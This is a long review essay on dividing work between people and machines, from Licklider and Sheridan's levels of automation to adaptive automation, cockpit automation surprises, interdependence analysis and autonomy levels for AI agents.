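J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who became an influential figure in computing, wanted computers to do a different part of the work, the clerical preparation for thinking. In the spring and summer of 1957 he recorded how he spent his working hours. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) reports that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, but the experimenters had all measured the noise differently. He spent several hours converting their figures, then saw what he needed in a few seconds. He admitted that he often chose problems because the clerical work was manageable.

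He therefore proposed that people should set goals, suggest hypotheses and judge results, while the computer searched, calculated, plotted graphs and tested models. The computer could evaluate possible actions statistically when there was enough evidence, but it would have a "clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and pattern recognition. People would also handle very improbable situations, which he considered too numerous to neglect.

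Edwards's computer could weigh only hypotheses that someone had already listed. Licklider wanted a computer to help while the person was still working out the question, and to answer fast enough to be useful in a battle. His proposal addresses a limitation of the formal approach, but his evidence was one man's diary. The diary shows where a computer could save time, but not that experts should keep the final weighing of evidence. Meehl's studies had found experts no better than a formula at that task, and often worse. Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary, because machines might eventually do most kinds of thinking better than people.

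### Combining people with machines that learn

Edwards relied on human estimates because nobody had records of how often Russia launched satellites before a war. Where such records existed, as in medicine, he preferred to count past cases. Programs later did more of the interpretation, at first with rules written by experts, as in the 1970s medical adviser MYCIN, and then by learning from past cases. Such a program produces its own prediction, so the designer now has two predictions to combine, the person's and the program's.

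In 2022, Mark Steyvers and colleagues combined human and machine judgements with a Bayesian model that treats the person's answer, the person's confidence and the machine's confidence as evidence. They applied it to people and programs identifying the same difficult images. A person and a machine together could outperform two people or two machines, even if one partner was less accurate. The allowable gap in accuracy depended on how closely the partners' confidence scores were correlated.

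Another method, learning to defer, gives each case to either a program or a person. David Madras and colleagues (2018) and Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag (2020) developed versions in which the program learns both to make predictions and to pass some cases to a person. The ideal rule is to pass a case to the person whenever the person is more likely to be right. If a program's reading of a scan has an estimated 70 percent chance of being right, the radiologist should read the scan if he or she is right about 80 percent of such scans, but not if the figure is only 60 percent. The Fitts list rests on the same comparison, but learning to defer makes it separately for every case. The method needs records of the person's past decisions, and it may go wrong if the person's skill changes once the program has taken the other cases.

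Both methods are easier when the designer knows how good the machine is. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) study what a person can safely do without knowing this. In their model, the person knows how reliable their own forecasts are and how closely the AI's forecasts resemble them, but not how closely the AI's forecasts follow the truth. The method takes the part of the AI's forecast that could not be predicted from the person's forecast and adds a cautious fraction of it to the person's forecast. This is certain to reduce the average squared error if the AI's forecasts follow the truth to at least some minimum degree and its errors do not tend to go the same way as the person's.

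If the errors do go together, the guarantee holds only when

γ < δ × (share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is noise)

Here γ is the largest possible covariance (a measure of how far two quantities vary together) between the person's errors and the AI's, and δ is the smallest possible covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth. If δ is 0.4 and half the variation in the person's forecasts is noise, γ must be below 0.2 for the person to use the AI safely. For a better forecaster, with only a tenth noise, γ must be below 0.04. A good expert can therefore safely use an unfamiliar AI only if the two share very little error.

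Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, two OpenAI models from 2025. On questions about future events, the errors of people and AI had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. On the results of 43 social science experiments, the correlation was 0.22. Telling the AI to argue against the obvious answer lowered the correlations to 0.50 and −0.34, but the combined forecasts improved only slightly. Byun and Wilder combined stored forecasts by calculation, so people could not misjudge how far to follow the AI, as they often do in experiments on joint performance.

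Statistically adjusting the human forecasts, without using the AI, produced a much larger gain. The best adjustment cut their average squared error on future events from 0.514 to 0.154, and adding the AI's forecasts lowered it to 0.153 at best.

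## The view that a human supervisor should set the level of automation

Once computers could operate controls as well as analyze evidence, engineers had to decide how much a machine should do before involving a person. One influential answer was supervisory control, in which the operator sets goals and monitors the work while a computer controls it from moment to moment.

### Control across a delay

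The idea grew out of work on robots in places that people could not easily reach. Sheridan recounts in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that by 1965 laboratory experiments had shown how hard it is to control a distant arm or vehicle through a time delay. The same problem then arose with the Surveyor craft on the Moon.

A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return, so an operator on Earth who guides a robot's hand there by watching a screen sees the effect of each command that much later. An operator who made corrections about twice a second, as Craik's gunner did, would make five before seeing the effect of the first, and the hand would probably overshoot. The safe method is to move the hand a little, then stop and wait for the picture, but twenty such moves require almost a minute of waiting.

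In 1967 Ferrell and Sheridan proposed a way to work around the delay in controlling a remote robot arm. The operator sends a goal, and a computer next to the arm carries it out using its own sensors. The delay then affects each instruction instead of each movement. Sheridan notes that the method also helps when there is no delay, for example when a robot would drop an object before a distant person could react.

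In the late 1970s T. L. Brooks, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was developing an arm that could take a nut off a bolt. The operator guided the hand onto the nut, pressed a button to record the position, and then recorded a grip and a half-turn. The arm then tested whether the nut was free by pulling gently on it. If the resistance exceeded a set force, the arm turned the nut again; otherwise, the program ended. The operator could interrupt at any time by pulling the control stick or pressing a stop button.

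The operator no longer had to turn the nut, but he had to work out in advance how the machine would detect that it had finished. He also had to watch for cases he had not anticipated, such as a rusted nut that would never come off.

### Ten levels

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody could yet build a robot to replace them. Many people at the time thought of a system as either automated or not. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a later book by Sheridan, the pair proposed a scale to counter this idea. A level of automation is a position on such a scale, from full human control to full machine control. In plain words, their ten levels are:

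1. The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person may ignore.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not do it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it.
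7. The computer does the whole job and always tells the person afterwards.
8. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked.
9. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if its program determines that the person should know.
10. The computer also determines whether to do the job at all.

Suppose an aircraft is flying towards a hillside. At level 3, the computer displays several escape routes and recommends a climb to the left. At level 5, it prepares the climb and flies it when the pilot presses a button. At level 6, it announces that it will climb in four seconds unless the pilot cancels. At level 7, it climbs and then informs the pilot.

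Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens if the pilot does nothing. An unconscious pilot dies at level 5 but survives at level 6. However, a busy pilot at level 6 may fail to cancel a climb into the path of another aircraft.

The scale also combines the computer's authority to act with how much it tells the person. Its authority increases up to level 7, while from 7 to 9 it mostly gives the person less information. A designer might want a machine with full authority that reports constantly, and there is no reason to count less reporting as more automation. The levels are only ranked, so level 8 is not twice as automated as level 4.

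### A level for each stage

A single number for the level of automation also doesn't show which part of the work the machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a function into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage has its own level of automation.

Two systems that protect aircraft from hitting the ground show the difference. One is an ordinary cockpit warning, and the other is the F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015) describes.

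| Stage | Cockpit warning | F-16 system |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High: tracks height and position | High: monitors continuously for an impending impact |
| Analysing it | High: predicts a collision | High: also projects possible escape paths |
| Deciding | Medium: tells the pilot to pull up | High: selects the escape and the moment to begin it |
| Acting | None: the pilot flies the climb | High: flies the recovery and returns control with the wings level |

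Parasuraman and his co-authors proposed that a designer choose a provisional level of automation for each stage and check how it would affect the operator. The main checks are on mental workload, situation awareness (knowing what is happening and what will happen next), complacency (monitoring a machine less closely than its reliability warrants) and loss of skill. The designer then considers the machine's reliability, the harm from a wrong decision or action, and how easily the machine would fit into the rest of the system. If a level fails a check, the designer changes it and repeats the checks.

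These checks answer the critics' objection that the Fitts list ignored the operator's remaining work. But the criteria of Parasuraman and colleagues do not specify how much operator skill a designer should give up for a given reduction in workload.

The U.S. Air Force recommends automating only where necessary, and at the lowest level that will do the job. It encourages automation that gathers information or carries out routine tasks, and urges caution about automation that generates options and makes decisions. De Winter and Dodou's rule, that a machine must take any function it performs better than a human, would often lead to a higher level of automation.

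### Choosing by expected cost

For one kind of function, detecting failures, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, provided a way to calculate the choice. The designer needs to know how often the person and the machine each miss a real failure and raise a false alarm, how common failures are, and what each outcome costs or gains. If correct decisions cost nothing, the comparison is:

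expected cost = (misses × cost of a miss) + (false alarms × cost of a false alarm)

In this invented example, 20 of 1,000 events are real failures and the rest are harmless. The person catches 90 percent of the failures and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the harmless events. The machine catches 99 percent of the failures but raises a false alarm on 10 percent of the harmless events. A missed failure costs 1,000.

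| Arrangement | Misses | False alarms | Total cost if a false alarm costs 10 | Total cost if it costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 2 | 49 | 2,490 | 4,450 |
| Machine alone | 0.2 | 98 | 1,180 | 5,100 |

The better choice changes from automation to a person when the cost of a false alarm rises above about 37, even though the accuracy of each is unchanged. The designer should therefore automate if a false alarm costs 10 but use a person if it costs 50.

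The result also depends on how rare failures are. If only 5 of the 1,000 events were real, the person would do slightly better even at 10 per false alarm, with a lower total (about 998, against 1,045 for the machine). A machine that is worth using in a test with many failures may therefore be a poor choice for a plant where failures almost never happen.

Sheridan and Parasuraman note that designers can compare different modes of automation in the same way. Suppose the machine proposes a response and the person must approve it, as at level 5. If their errors are unrelated, both will recognise a real failure 0.90 × 0.99 = 89.1 percent of the time, which leaves 2.18 misses. Both will be wrong about a harmless event 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5 percent of the time, which gives 4.9 false alarms. The total cost is 2,229 if a false alarm costs 10 and 2,425 if it costs 50. Approval is therefore much the best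 arrangement when a false alarm costs 50, but the machine alone is still best when it costs 10. If the person approves whatever the machine proposes, the total cost is the same as for the machine alone, which is 5,100 when a false alarm costs 50.

Finding the figures is harder than doing the arithmetic. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, cite Price's 1985 judgement that function allocation methods need large amounts of human performance data, calibrated to the conditions of each new design. "Such data do not now exist, and they probably never will," Price wrote. An operator's performance may also change in response to the machine. In the example, only about one in six of the machine's alarms is real, and an operator who learns this may start to ignore them.

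Despite these problems, the calculation is useful because designers must state how bad they think a false alarm would be. A false alarm may cause an unnecessary shutdown in a nuclear plant, or a violent manoeuvre close to the ground in an aircraft. If designers disagree about how bad these outcomes are, measuring the machine more accurately will not settle the disagreement.

### Changing the level during the work

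The level of automation that suits a quiet cruise may not suit a difficult landing, so adaptive automation changes the level while the operator works. Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), in *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, trace the idea to Licklider and describe how researchers developed it in the 1980s, partly under a US Navy programme on intelligent cockpits.

Designers can trigger a change in several ways. The simplest trigger is an event, such as an approaching missile, which causes the machine to take over part of the defence. A computer can also monitor the operator's performance for a decline, or use a model to predict when the workload will be too high. These methods are less useful when the operator mainly watches a screen, because there is little performance to measure. Glenn Wilson, one of Hancock's co-authors, therefore recommends measuring the operator's brain,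 heart and eye signals. A program first learns what these signals look like under different workloads. It then monitors them throughout the task, and the system provides help when they match the pattern for overload.

One experiment did the opposite and gave work back to people who had too little to do. In Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), participants tracked a target and managed fuel in a flight simulation while a machine monitored the engines, and they had to notice when the machine failed. They worked for three 30-minute sessions, and all the groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. One group then took over the engine task for 10 minutes. In another group, only those who had been monitoring poorly did so. After the machine resumed the task, both groups caught significantly more of its failures than before. The group on a fixed schedule improved without anyone measuring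 individual performance, so a period of manual work may help even when it is not timed to suit the individual. The experiment was too short to show whether the benefit would last through months of routine work.

Hancock and colleagues cite other experiments in which adaptive automation evened out workload or improved situation awareness. But *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) points out that automation can harm performance if it fails to reduce the operator's load or only makes it more diffuse. The transfer between levels of automation therefore needs to be designed as carefully as the levels themselves.

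Researchers have not settled whether the operator or the machine should change the level of automation. An operator who controls the level knows what it is, but has one more thing to do at the busiest moment. A machine can change it instantly, but the operator may not notice. The U.S. Air Force would leave the choice to the airman in most cases, with exceptions for an airman who has lost consciousness or communications, attacks too fast for a person to answer, and an imminent collision. Even then, it wants the machine to display clearly what it is doing and to allow a manual override.

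Letting a human supervisor set the level of automation is a sensible default, except in cases like the hillside example, where the recovery must begin at the last possible instant. A pilot cannot supervise such a recovery and can only decide beforehand whether to fly with the system switched on.

### The Defense Science Board's objection

By 2012 the US armed forces were spending much time and money defining levels of autonomy for unmanned vehicles and using them as development milestones. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, called these efforts counterproductive in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). The Board thought that they focused attention on the computer rather than on its collaboration with the operator, and that they implied a vehicle could stay at one level for a whole mission. In practice a mission consists of many functions, often running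 at once, and people and computers may share each one differently from minute to minute.

The Board argued that designers who concentrate on the vehicle neglect the people needed to make it useful. It was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol by unmanned aircraft. The Predator drone collected so much data that the number of analysts had to rise by 30 percent, yet only 5 percent of the data reached soldiers on foot. A level of automation assigned to the aircraft would not reveal these staffing and data problems. But the Board did not compare programmes that used levels of automation with programmes that did not, so these cases are examples of poor design but do not show that using levels caused it.

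In place of levels, the Defense Science Board proposed examining a system from three angles:

- who uses it, from the pilot of one vehicle to the commander of a mission
- how the work changes between take-off, the main task and landing
- what each gain in capability costs elsewhere, as when a plan that is ideal for expected conditions becomes hard to revise

The Board still wanted designers to allocate functions explicitly between person and computer, so its proposal departed less from the past than its criticism suggested. Advocates of interdependence analysis, which begins with what each party needs from the other, departed further from it.

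Defenders of the scales agree with part of the objection. The Defense Science Board itself wrote that developers had misread Sheridan, who meant the levels as a vocabulary for describing the state of an interaction at a given time. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that the 1978 paper was never meant to guide design. The Air Force kept the levels in 2015 but applied them to individual functions and let them change during a mission, which answers the complaint about one level per vehicle.

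David Kaber, an engineer who had run experiments on levels of automation, defended them more strongly when he opened a journal's special issue on the subject. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he conceded that such experiments had given inconsistent results, but argued that levels were handy and that designers should not discard them without a replacement. He wanted more detailed scales that would predict performance better. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, also argued that researchers could answer some of the concerns by simplifying or elaborating the stages model.

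Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that more detail would help. In a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, they found only four that had used participants other than students, and they added a fifth, their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators. In routine work, performance was better with more automation in one of the five, worse in another, and not clearly different in the other three.

Five experiments are too few to show that levels never matter to professionals. "No clear difference" here means that the researchers found no statistically significant difference, which could easily happen in a small experiment even if the level had some effect. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that a later paper by the same critics had not properly tested the main prediction, that more automation helps while it works and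 hurts more when it fails. Even so, a control room designer has little evidence for predicting what moving up one level would do.

Practical experience also counts against rigid scales. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a US aviation working group which found that several airlines had started with fixed definitions of levels and then dropped them. Pilots can select the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in combinations that cannot be ranked in order from less to more automation. A speaker at a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

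### Scales for cars and AI agents

Level scales remain common in driving. The engineering society SAE International uses a scale with six levels, which the US road safety regulator has adopted. At level 0 the driver does all the driving. At level 1 the car steers or controls its speed, and at level 2 it does both while the driver keeps watch. At level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions, but the driver must take over when prompted. At level 4 the car still drives only in certain conditions, but within them it doesn't need the driver to take over. At level 5 it can drive anywhere that a person could.

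The most important boundary is between levels 2 and 3, where the duty to watch the road passes from driver to car. Two cars that steer and brake equally well might fall on opposite sides of it. The level therefore reflects who is responsible more than how good the car is, and buyers can easily confuse the two. SAE presents its scale as a classification, not a specification. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that the scale leaves out automatic emergency braking, even though it takes control of the car at the most dangerous moment.

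Similar scales have appeared for AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps, such as writing and testing software. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck or about to do something risky, while an observer can watch and press an emergency stop. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a developer could make a very capable agent ask permission often.

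In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues rank agents by how much control the AI model has over what the program does next. They argue that the risks to people grow as users give up more control.

Defining levels of automation by the user's role makes the supervisor's job explicit, which the Defense Science Board had found military scales did not do. But a role is only useful if the user can perform it. An approver who receives one request after an agent has taken several hundred steps may have no practical way to check what the request depends on.

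## The view that coordination matters more than allocation

A person who approves a machine's requests without being able to check them has only formal authority. Changing the level of automation does not solve this, because the person still cannot see what the machine is doing or redirect it. From the early 1980s, some researchers argued that designers should begin with how person and machine work together rather than with which of them does what.

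### Person and machine as one system

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods proposed this approach in 1983 and called it cognitive systems engineering. In their paper, reprinted as *Cognitive systems engineering* (1999), they contrasted it with earlier research, which dealt mainly with the physical and physiological side of working with machines. Hollnagel and Lind argued that some systems had become too complex for either human factors or control theory, the source of Craik's account of the gunner.

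*Cognitive Technologies* (Woods, 1985) defined a cognitive system as one that pursues goals and uses knowledge of itself and its surroundings to monitor, plan and change what it does. A person is a cognitive system, and Woods allowed that a computer program could be one too. He and Hollnagel added that a person and a program working together form a single system, which designers should model and test as a whole.

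The emphasis on coordination changes what counts as a good machine. Woods described a typical computer adviser of the time, which asked the user questions and then gave a solution for the user to accept or reject. Its designers judged it by how often its solutions were right, but the user had to catch the wrong ones with little help from the program. Woods quoted a complaint about programs that lay out circuit wiring. Such a program works alone and leaves five wires unconnected. The engineer does not know why it put everything else where it did, so he has to rethink the problem from the beginning.

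Woods also thought that such programs were unfair to their users, who remain responsible for the result while the program controls how the problem is solved. A user who overrules good advice is at fault, and so is one who follows bad advice. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, call this a double bind and give an example that involves no computer. After the Three Mile Island accident, managers at one nuclear plant ordered workers to follow every written procedure exactly. The procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradicted each other. Workers could be blamed for following them or for departing from them, and coped by "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said".

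Woods wanted programs to act more like good human advisers. Alty and Coombs studied university computer users and found that unsatisfactory advisers ran the conversation much as the programs did. They asked for particular facts and then announced an answer, which often solved only the immediate difficulty. In the better conversations, adviser and user worked out together what the problem was. A program could do something similar by criticising the user's plan, for example by warning of a side effect.

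### Technicians and an expert system

Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, studied technicians using an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists, to find faults in an electromechanical device. The system told the technician what to observe or measure, used the answers to choose the next test, and eventually named a fault. Its designers had given the technician the job of gathering data.

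Some technicians did only that job. Others formed their own ideas about the fault, considered why the program called for each test, and intervened when its diagnosis seemed to be going wrong. The active technicians did better because the work seldom went as the designers had planned. Instructions were ambiguous, technicians made mistakes in carrying them out, and the program did not cover some situations. When a technician made a wrong entry, the program kept using it. A technician who understood the purpose of the tests could notice that the questions had stopped making sense and go back.

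Roth and colleagues did not assign technicians to be active or passive, so the more skilled ones may have been both more active and more successful. If so, telling a passive technician to join in might achieve little. A 1984 experiment by Smith and Goodman, which Woods and colleagues cite, helps with this problem because the experimenters varied the instructions. People assembling an electrical circuit made more errors with a bare list of steps than with instructions that also explained how the steps related to the circuit's structure and function.

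Operators need knowledge as well as an active role. Woods and colleagues describe studies of nuclear plant operators who followed written instructions in real and simulated accidents. Some kept to a rule after circumstances had changed. Others saw that the rule no longer fitted but adapted it badly, for instance by missing a side effect. A designer who wants operators to depart from a plan safely therefore has to give them the knowledge to do so.

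### Surprises in the cockpit

Airline pilots had similar trouble with the flight management system, the computer that can fly an airliner along a programmed route. In a study published in 1994, Nadine Sarter and Woods asked experienced pilots to fly a simulated trip that included situations chosen to test their understanding of the system. The pilots had little difficulty with routine flying, but many had gaps in their knowledge of how the system behaved in less common situations, and they sometimes lost track of what it was doing. Sarter and Woods called the resulting events automation surprises.

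Many surprises involve modes, which are settings that change what a control does. For example, a pilot might use one knob to set either the angle or the rate of descent, depending on the mode. If he dials in 33, one mode sets an angle of 3.3 degrees, which at 150 knots is a descent of just under 900 feet a minute. The other sets a rate of 3,300 feet a minute, nearly four times as fast. If he mistakes the mode, the computer correctly carries out a command he didn't intend.

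A pilot flying by hand has no mode to remember. The computer takes over the work of holding the descent but adds the work of keeping track of the computer. The belief that nothing else changes when a machine takes over a task is the "substitution myth", a term that Sarter, Woods and Charles Billings introduced in 1997. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, reproduce their comparison of what automation promised with what happened:

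- It promised to free people's attention, but gave them more activities to keep track of.
- It promised to reduce the knowledge people needed, but demanded new knowledge and skills.
- It promised to work with the same feedback to the operator as before, but people needed new kinds of feedback for their new roles.
- It promised more flexibility, but the extra options and modes created new ways to go wrong.

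Operators may not keep the time that automation saves. Woods and Hollnagel proposed a "law of stretched systems", under which organisations use any improvement to work faster or harder. If a computer makes each flight easier to control, managers may schedule more flights.

These observations are good evidence that automation changes the operator's job, but not that the change is usually for the worse. The comparison lists harms without measuring them, and a pilot who has to learn a dozen modes may still fly more safely with the computer than without it.

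### Dekker and Woods's argument

Sidney Dekker and Woods drew a general conclusion from such cases. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, took their title from the nickname of the Fitts list. Their argument, with some detail from the quotations in de Winter and Dodou, runs as follows:

1. Methods that divide work by comparing abilities assume that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses.
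2. If that were true, a designer could give a function to a computer and change only who performs it.
3. In fact automation transforms how people work, and they have to adapt their skills and routines to it.
4. Using a computer's strength therefore does not simply remove a human weakness. It creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often ones that nobody expected.
5. A comparison made before the change does not describe the people who will work with the machine afterwards, and a longer or more precise list will have the same fault.
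6. Designers should therefore stop asking who does what and ask, "How do we make them get along together?"

The cockpit studies support steps 3 and 4, but step 6 goes further than the earlier steps justify. If people's abilities change after automation, a designer can measure them again with the new machine and revise the division of work. An article in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* takes this approach, accepting that substitution is a myth but adding the work of supervising the machine to engineers' models. If a computer takes over a check that used to take an operator ten minutes, and supervising the computer takes four, the automation saves six minutes, not ten. The designer is still allocating functions, but now counts the work of supervision.

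This correction works for changes that a designer can foresee or test. It is less useful for surprises that appear only after years of service, where it is better to ask how people and machines can get along. An operator who can see what the machine is doing and redirect it may recover from a problem the designer never imagined.

### Ten challenges for a machine in a team

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, named two properties that designers should build in from the start. Observability lets people see what the machine is doing and will do next, and directability lets them change its course easily when they need to. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity*, expanded these into a longer list based on how people coordinate with one another.

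People who work together make what Klein and colleagues call a Basic Compact. This is an agreement, often unspoken, to pursue shared goals, to repair misunderstandings and to give notice before dropping out. A driver rushing someone to hospital may put on the hazard lights to warn other drivers not to expect normal behaviour. Besides this agreement, the members of a team need common ground (the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that they share), and they must be able to predict and direct one another. Nine of the ten challenges fit under these three needs:

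| Need | What the machine must do |
|---|---|
| Common ground | Keep to the Basic Compact, and signal when it cannot do its part |
| | Interpret people's signals, such as pauses and a faster pace |
| | Help direct attention to what matters without swamping people with messages |
| Mutual predictability | Model what people intend and whether they are in trouble |
| | Behave predictably, and predict what others will do |
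| | Make its state, intentions and limits obvious |
| Mutual directability | Let people adjust its behaviour as conditions change |
| | Negotiate over goals |
| | Treat every plan as provisional and open to revision |

The tenth challenge, limiting the effort that coordination requires, applies to all the others because every signal takes someone's time. During an army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, an important event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether a member of his staff had noticed it, so he telephoned to check. The display gave both men the same information, but the commander still had to spend time finding out whether they had common ground.

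An autopilot can fail at several challenges at once when ice forms on an aircraft's wings. If the ice builds up unevenly, one wing lifts less than the other, and the autopilot compensates. The aircraft appears to the crew to be flying normally until the autopilot nears the limit of what it can correct. They may then take over too late, or unprepared for the forces on the controls. Comparing the abilities of human and machine would not reveal this problem, because the autopilot performs its allotted task well throughout.

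The usual remedy is an alarm, but an alarm with a fixed threshold tends to sound too early in some conditions and too late in others. Klein and colleagues wanted the autopilot to signal when it was working unusually hard, as a human copilot might. They also saw that their requirements could conflict. Automation that adapts to its operator's habits may become harder to predict, which makes the operator less willing to adapt to it.

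Klein and colleagues wrote that no existing or foreseeable machine could fully take part in a Basic Compact, partly because machines interpreted language so literally. That obstacle is much smaller in 2026, when AI systems can discuss and revise a plan. But fluent language would help the crew in the icing example only if the machine also detected that it was nearing its limit and warned them in time.

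### Analysing who depends on whom

An engineer cannot build "common ground" directly. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) complained that most advice about teamwork was too abstract for designers, and offered a method called interdependence analysis. They define interdependence as the relationships that people or machines rely on to manage their dependence on each other in a shared activity. This dependence can be unavoidable, as when a robot needs help with a load too heavy for it, or optional, as when one teammate warns another that it has started to rain. They suspect that handling the optional kind well distinguishes great teams from good ones.

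A designer using the method works through these steps:

1. Break the task into parts, and list the knowledge, skills and resources that each part requires.
2. For each part, list the possible arrangements, with one party performing it and the others supporting.
3. Rate the performer as able, able but unreliable, partly able or unable.
4. Rate each supporter by whether its help is essential, would improve reliability, would improve efficiency or is impossible.
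5. Work out what each party must be able to see, predict and direct for the chosen arrangements to work.
6. Build something that meets those needs, then repeat the analysis, because each solution can create new dependence.

A guide dog illustrates the last step. A blind person depends on the dog to find a safe path. Working together creates a new need for the person to tell the dog where to go.

Johnson and colleagues used the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Each team controlled a simulated humanoid robot through disaster-response tasks, with a delay of at least half a second in communications. One task was to pick up a hose, attach it to a pipe and turn a valve. For picking up the hose, the analysis comes out roughly like this:

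| Part of the task | Who can do it | Who can support it | What they must see | What they must predict | What they must direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the hose | Operator; the robot cannot | Robot, by sending video (essential) | Operator: the video. Robot: the position the operator marks | Operator: where the robot will reach for the hose | Operator: the marked position, if it drifts |
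| Walk to the hose | Robot | Operator, by choosing where it stands, but not with balance | Operator: the robot and the ground around it | Operator: where the robot will stop | Operator: the destination |
| Position the hand | Either, but neither reliably | The other one | Operator: hand and hose from several angles | Operator: whether the arm can reach | Operator: the hand or, if necessary, each joint |
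| Check the grip | Operator; the robot cannot | Robot, by sending data (essential) | Operator: the hose behind the hand | Operator: what the robot will do next | Operator: whether to go on, repeat or change the action |

The team used the analysis to decide where to put its effort. The operator could not help the robot balance across a half-second delay, so the programmers worked hard on making it walk reliably. They did not write a program to recognise the hose, because the operator could easily recognise it. The operator dragged a virtual hose onto the picture to show the robot where the real one was. A virtual arm turned red when the operator asked for a position that the real arm could not reach.

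At first the team tried to automate grasping and lifting completely by recording a successful attempt as a script and replaying it. This failed repeatedly because the robot could not position its hand reliably or check its own grip, and the operator could not do either while the script ran. The team then let the operator step through the script, but a failure still meant starting again. In the final version the operator could preview each action, then change, repeat or skip it.

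In five runs of the hose task, the team used 50 scripts, and the operator intervened in 25 of them. Eight scripts failed, and the team recovered every time. If each script had failed independently at that 16 percent rate, and any failure had ended the run, a run of ten scripts would have succeeded only about 17 percent of the time (0.84¹⁰). The operator used the virtual arm for 99 percent of arm commands and the older joint-by-joint control for the rest, but the team would have failed three of the five runs without that optional support.

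The team finished first among 26 teams, with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. DARPA had limited communications to encourage teams to make their robots more autonomous, but Johnson and colleagues accepted a penalty for using more of the link. Their victory shows that a team can use the method to build a very good system, but not how much the method contributed, since the winners may also have had better programmers or a better walking program. Comparing the three versions of the script is more informative because the team and the robot stayed the same, though Johnson and colleagues give no success rates for the first two.

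### The critics' replies

Engineers still have to decide what to build. De Winter and Dodou report that Gavan Lintern replied to Dekker and his colleagues that nobody who wants to work with engineers can seriously abandon function allocation. Lintern is right, and interdependence analysis supports his view. Its table has a column for who performs each part, and the winning team filled it by comparing abilities, giving balance to the robot and recognition to the operator because each was much better at that part. Johnson and colleagues improved on the Fitts list by asking what each party would then need from the other, and by keeping more than one arrangement available.

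Some functions also depend almost entirely on allocation. The F-16's automatic recovery, for example, leaves no time for the pilot and the system to coordinate once it begins.

Sheridan made a different objection in 2004. According to de Winter and Dodou, he said that nobody had yet defined human-machine cooperation in useful terms. Ten years later Johnson and colleagues offered a partial answer, a method for checking whether the operator can see the robot's hand, predict its next movement and stop it. But the method doesn't specify how much an operator should see. They warn that too much information can be as harmful as too little, advise designers to provide enough, and admit that choosing how to provide it will probably remain more of an art than a science.

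De Winter and Dodou object that theories of this kind are hard to prove wrong, because supporters can credit good coordination when a team succeeds and blame bad coordination when it fails. The objection is fair against the general claim that automation transforms work, since almost any result would fit that claim, but it is weaker against the particular claims. Researchers could give two groups of operators the same machine, let only one group preview and redirect the machine's actions, and introduce faults that neither group expected. If the group with more control recovered no more often, or lost more through delays and mistaken interventions than it gained, the coordination view would be wrong about that task.

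## The dispute over whether a machine can be a teammate

Interdependence analysis applies equally to a robot, an autopilot and a guide dog, so it does not settle how the operator should think of the machine. Since the 1980s some researchers have argued that a capable enough machine should be a member of the crew, with a job of its own. Others think "crew member" is a misleading description of a machine and a poor basis for designing one.

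### What the teammate view adds

Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, compare two machines on which a fighter pilot's life might depend, an autopilot and an autonomous drone. The pilot sets a heading and altitude on the autopilot, much as a passenger selects a floor in a lift, and can easily check the result. The same pilot would probably balk at flying a dangerous mission with the drone in place of a trusted wingman. The pilot would first want to know whether the drone would help when needed, whether it detected the same threats, and whether the two could communicate fast enough as the fight changed.

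A good human wingman meets these concerns in four ways, and the teammate view asks the same of the drone:

- **A role.** The drone has its own part of the work, such as watching for attackers from behind, and the pilot leaves that part to it.
- **A shared goal.** The drone abandons its patrol if the mission now requires something else.
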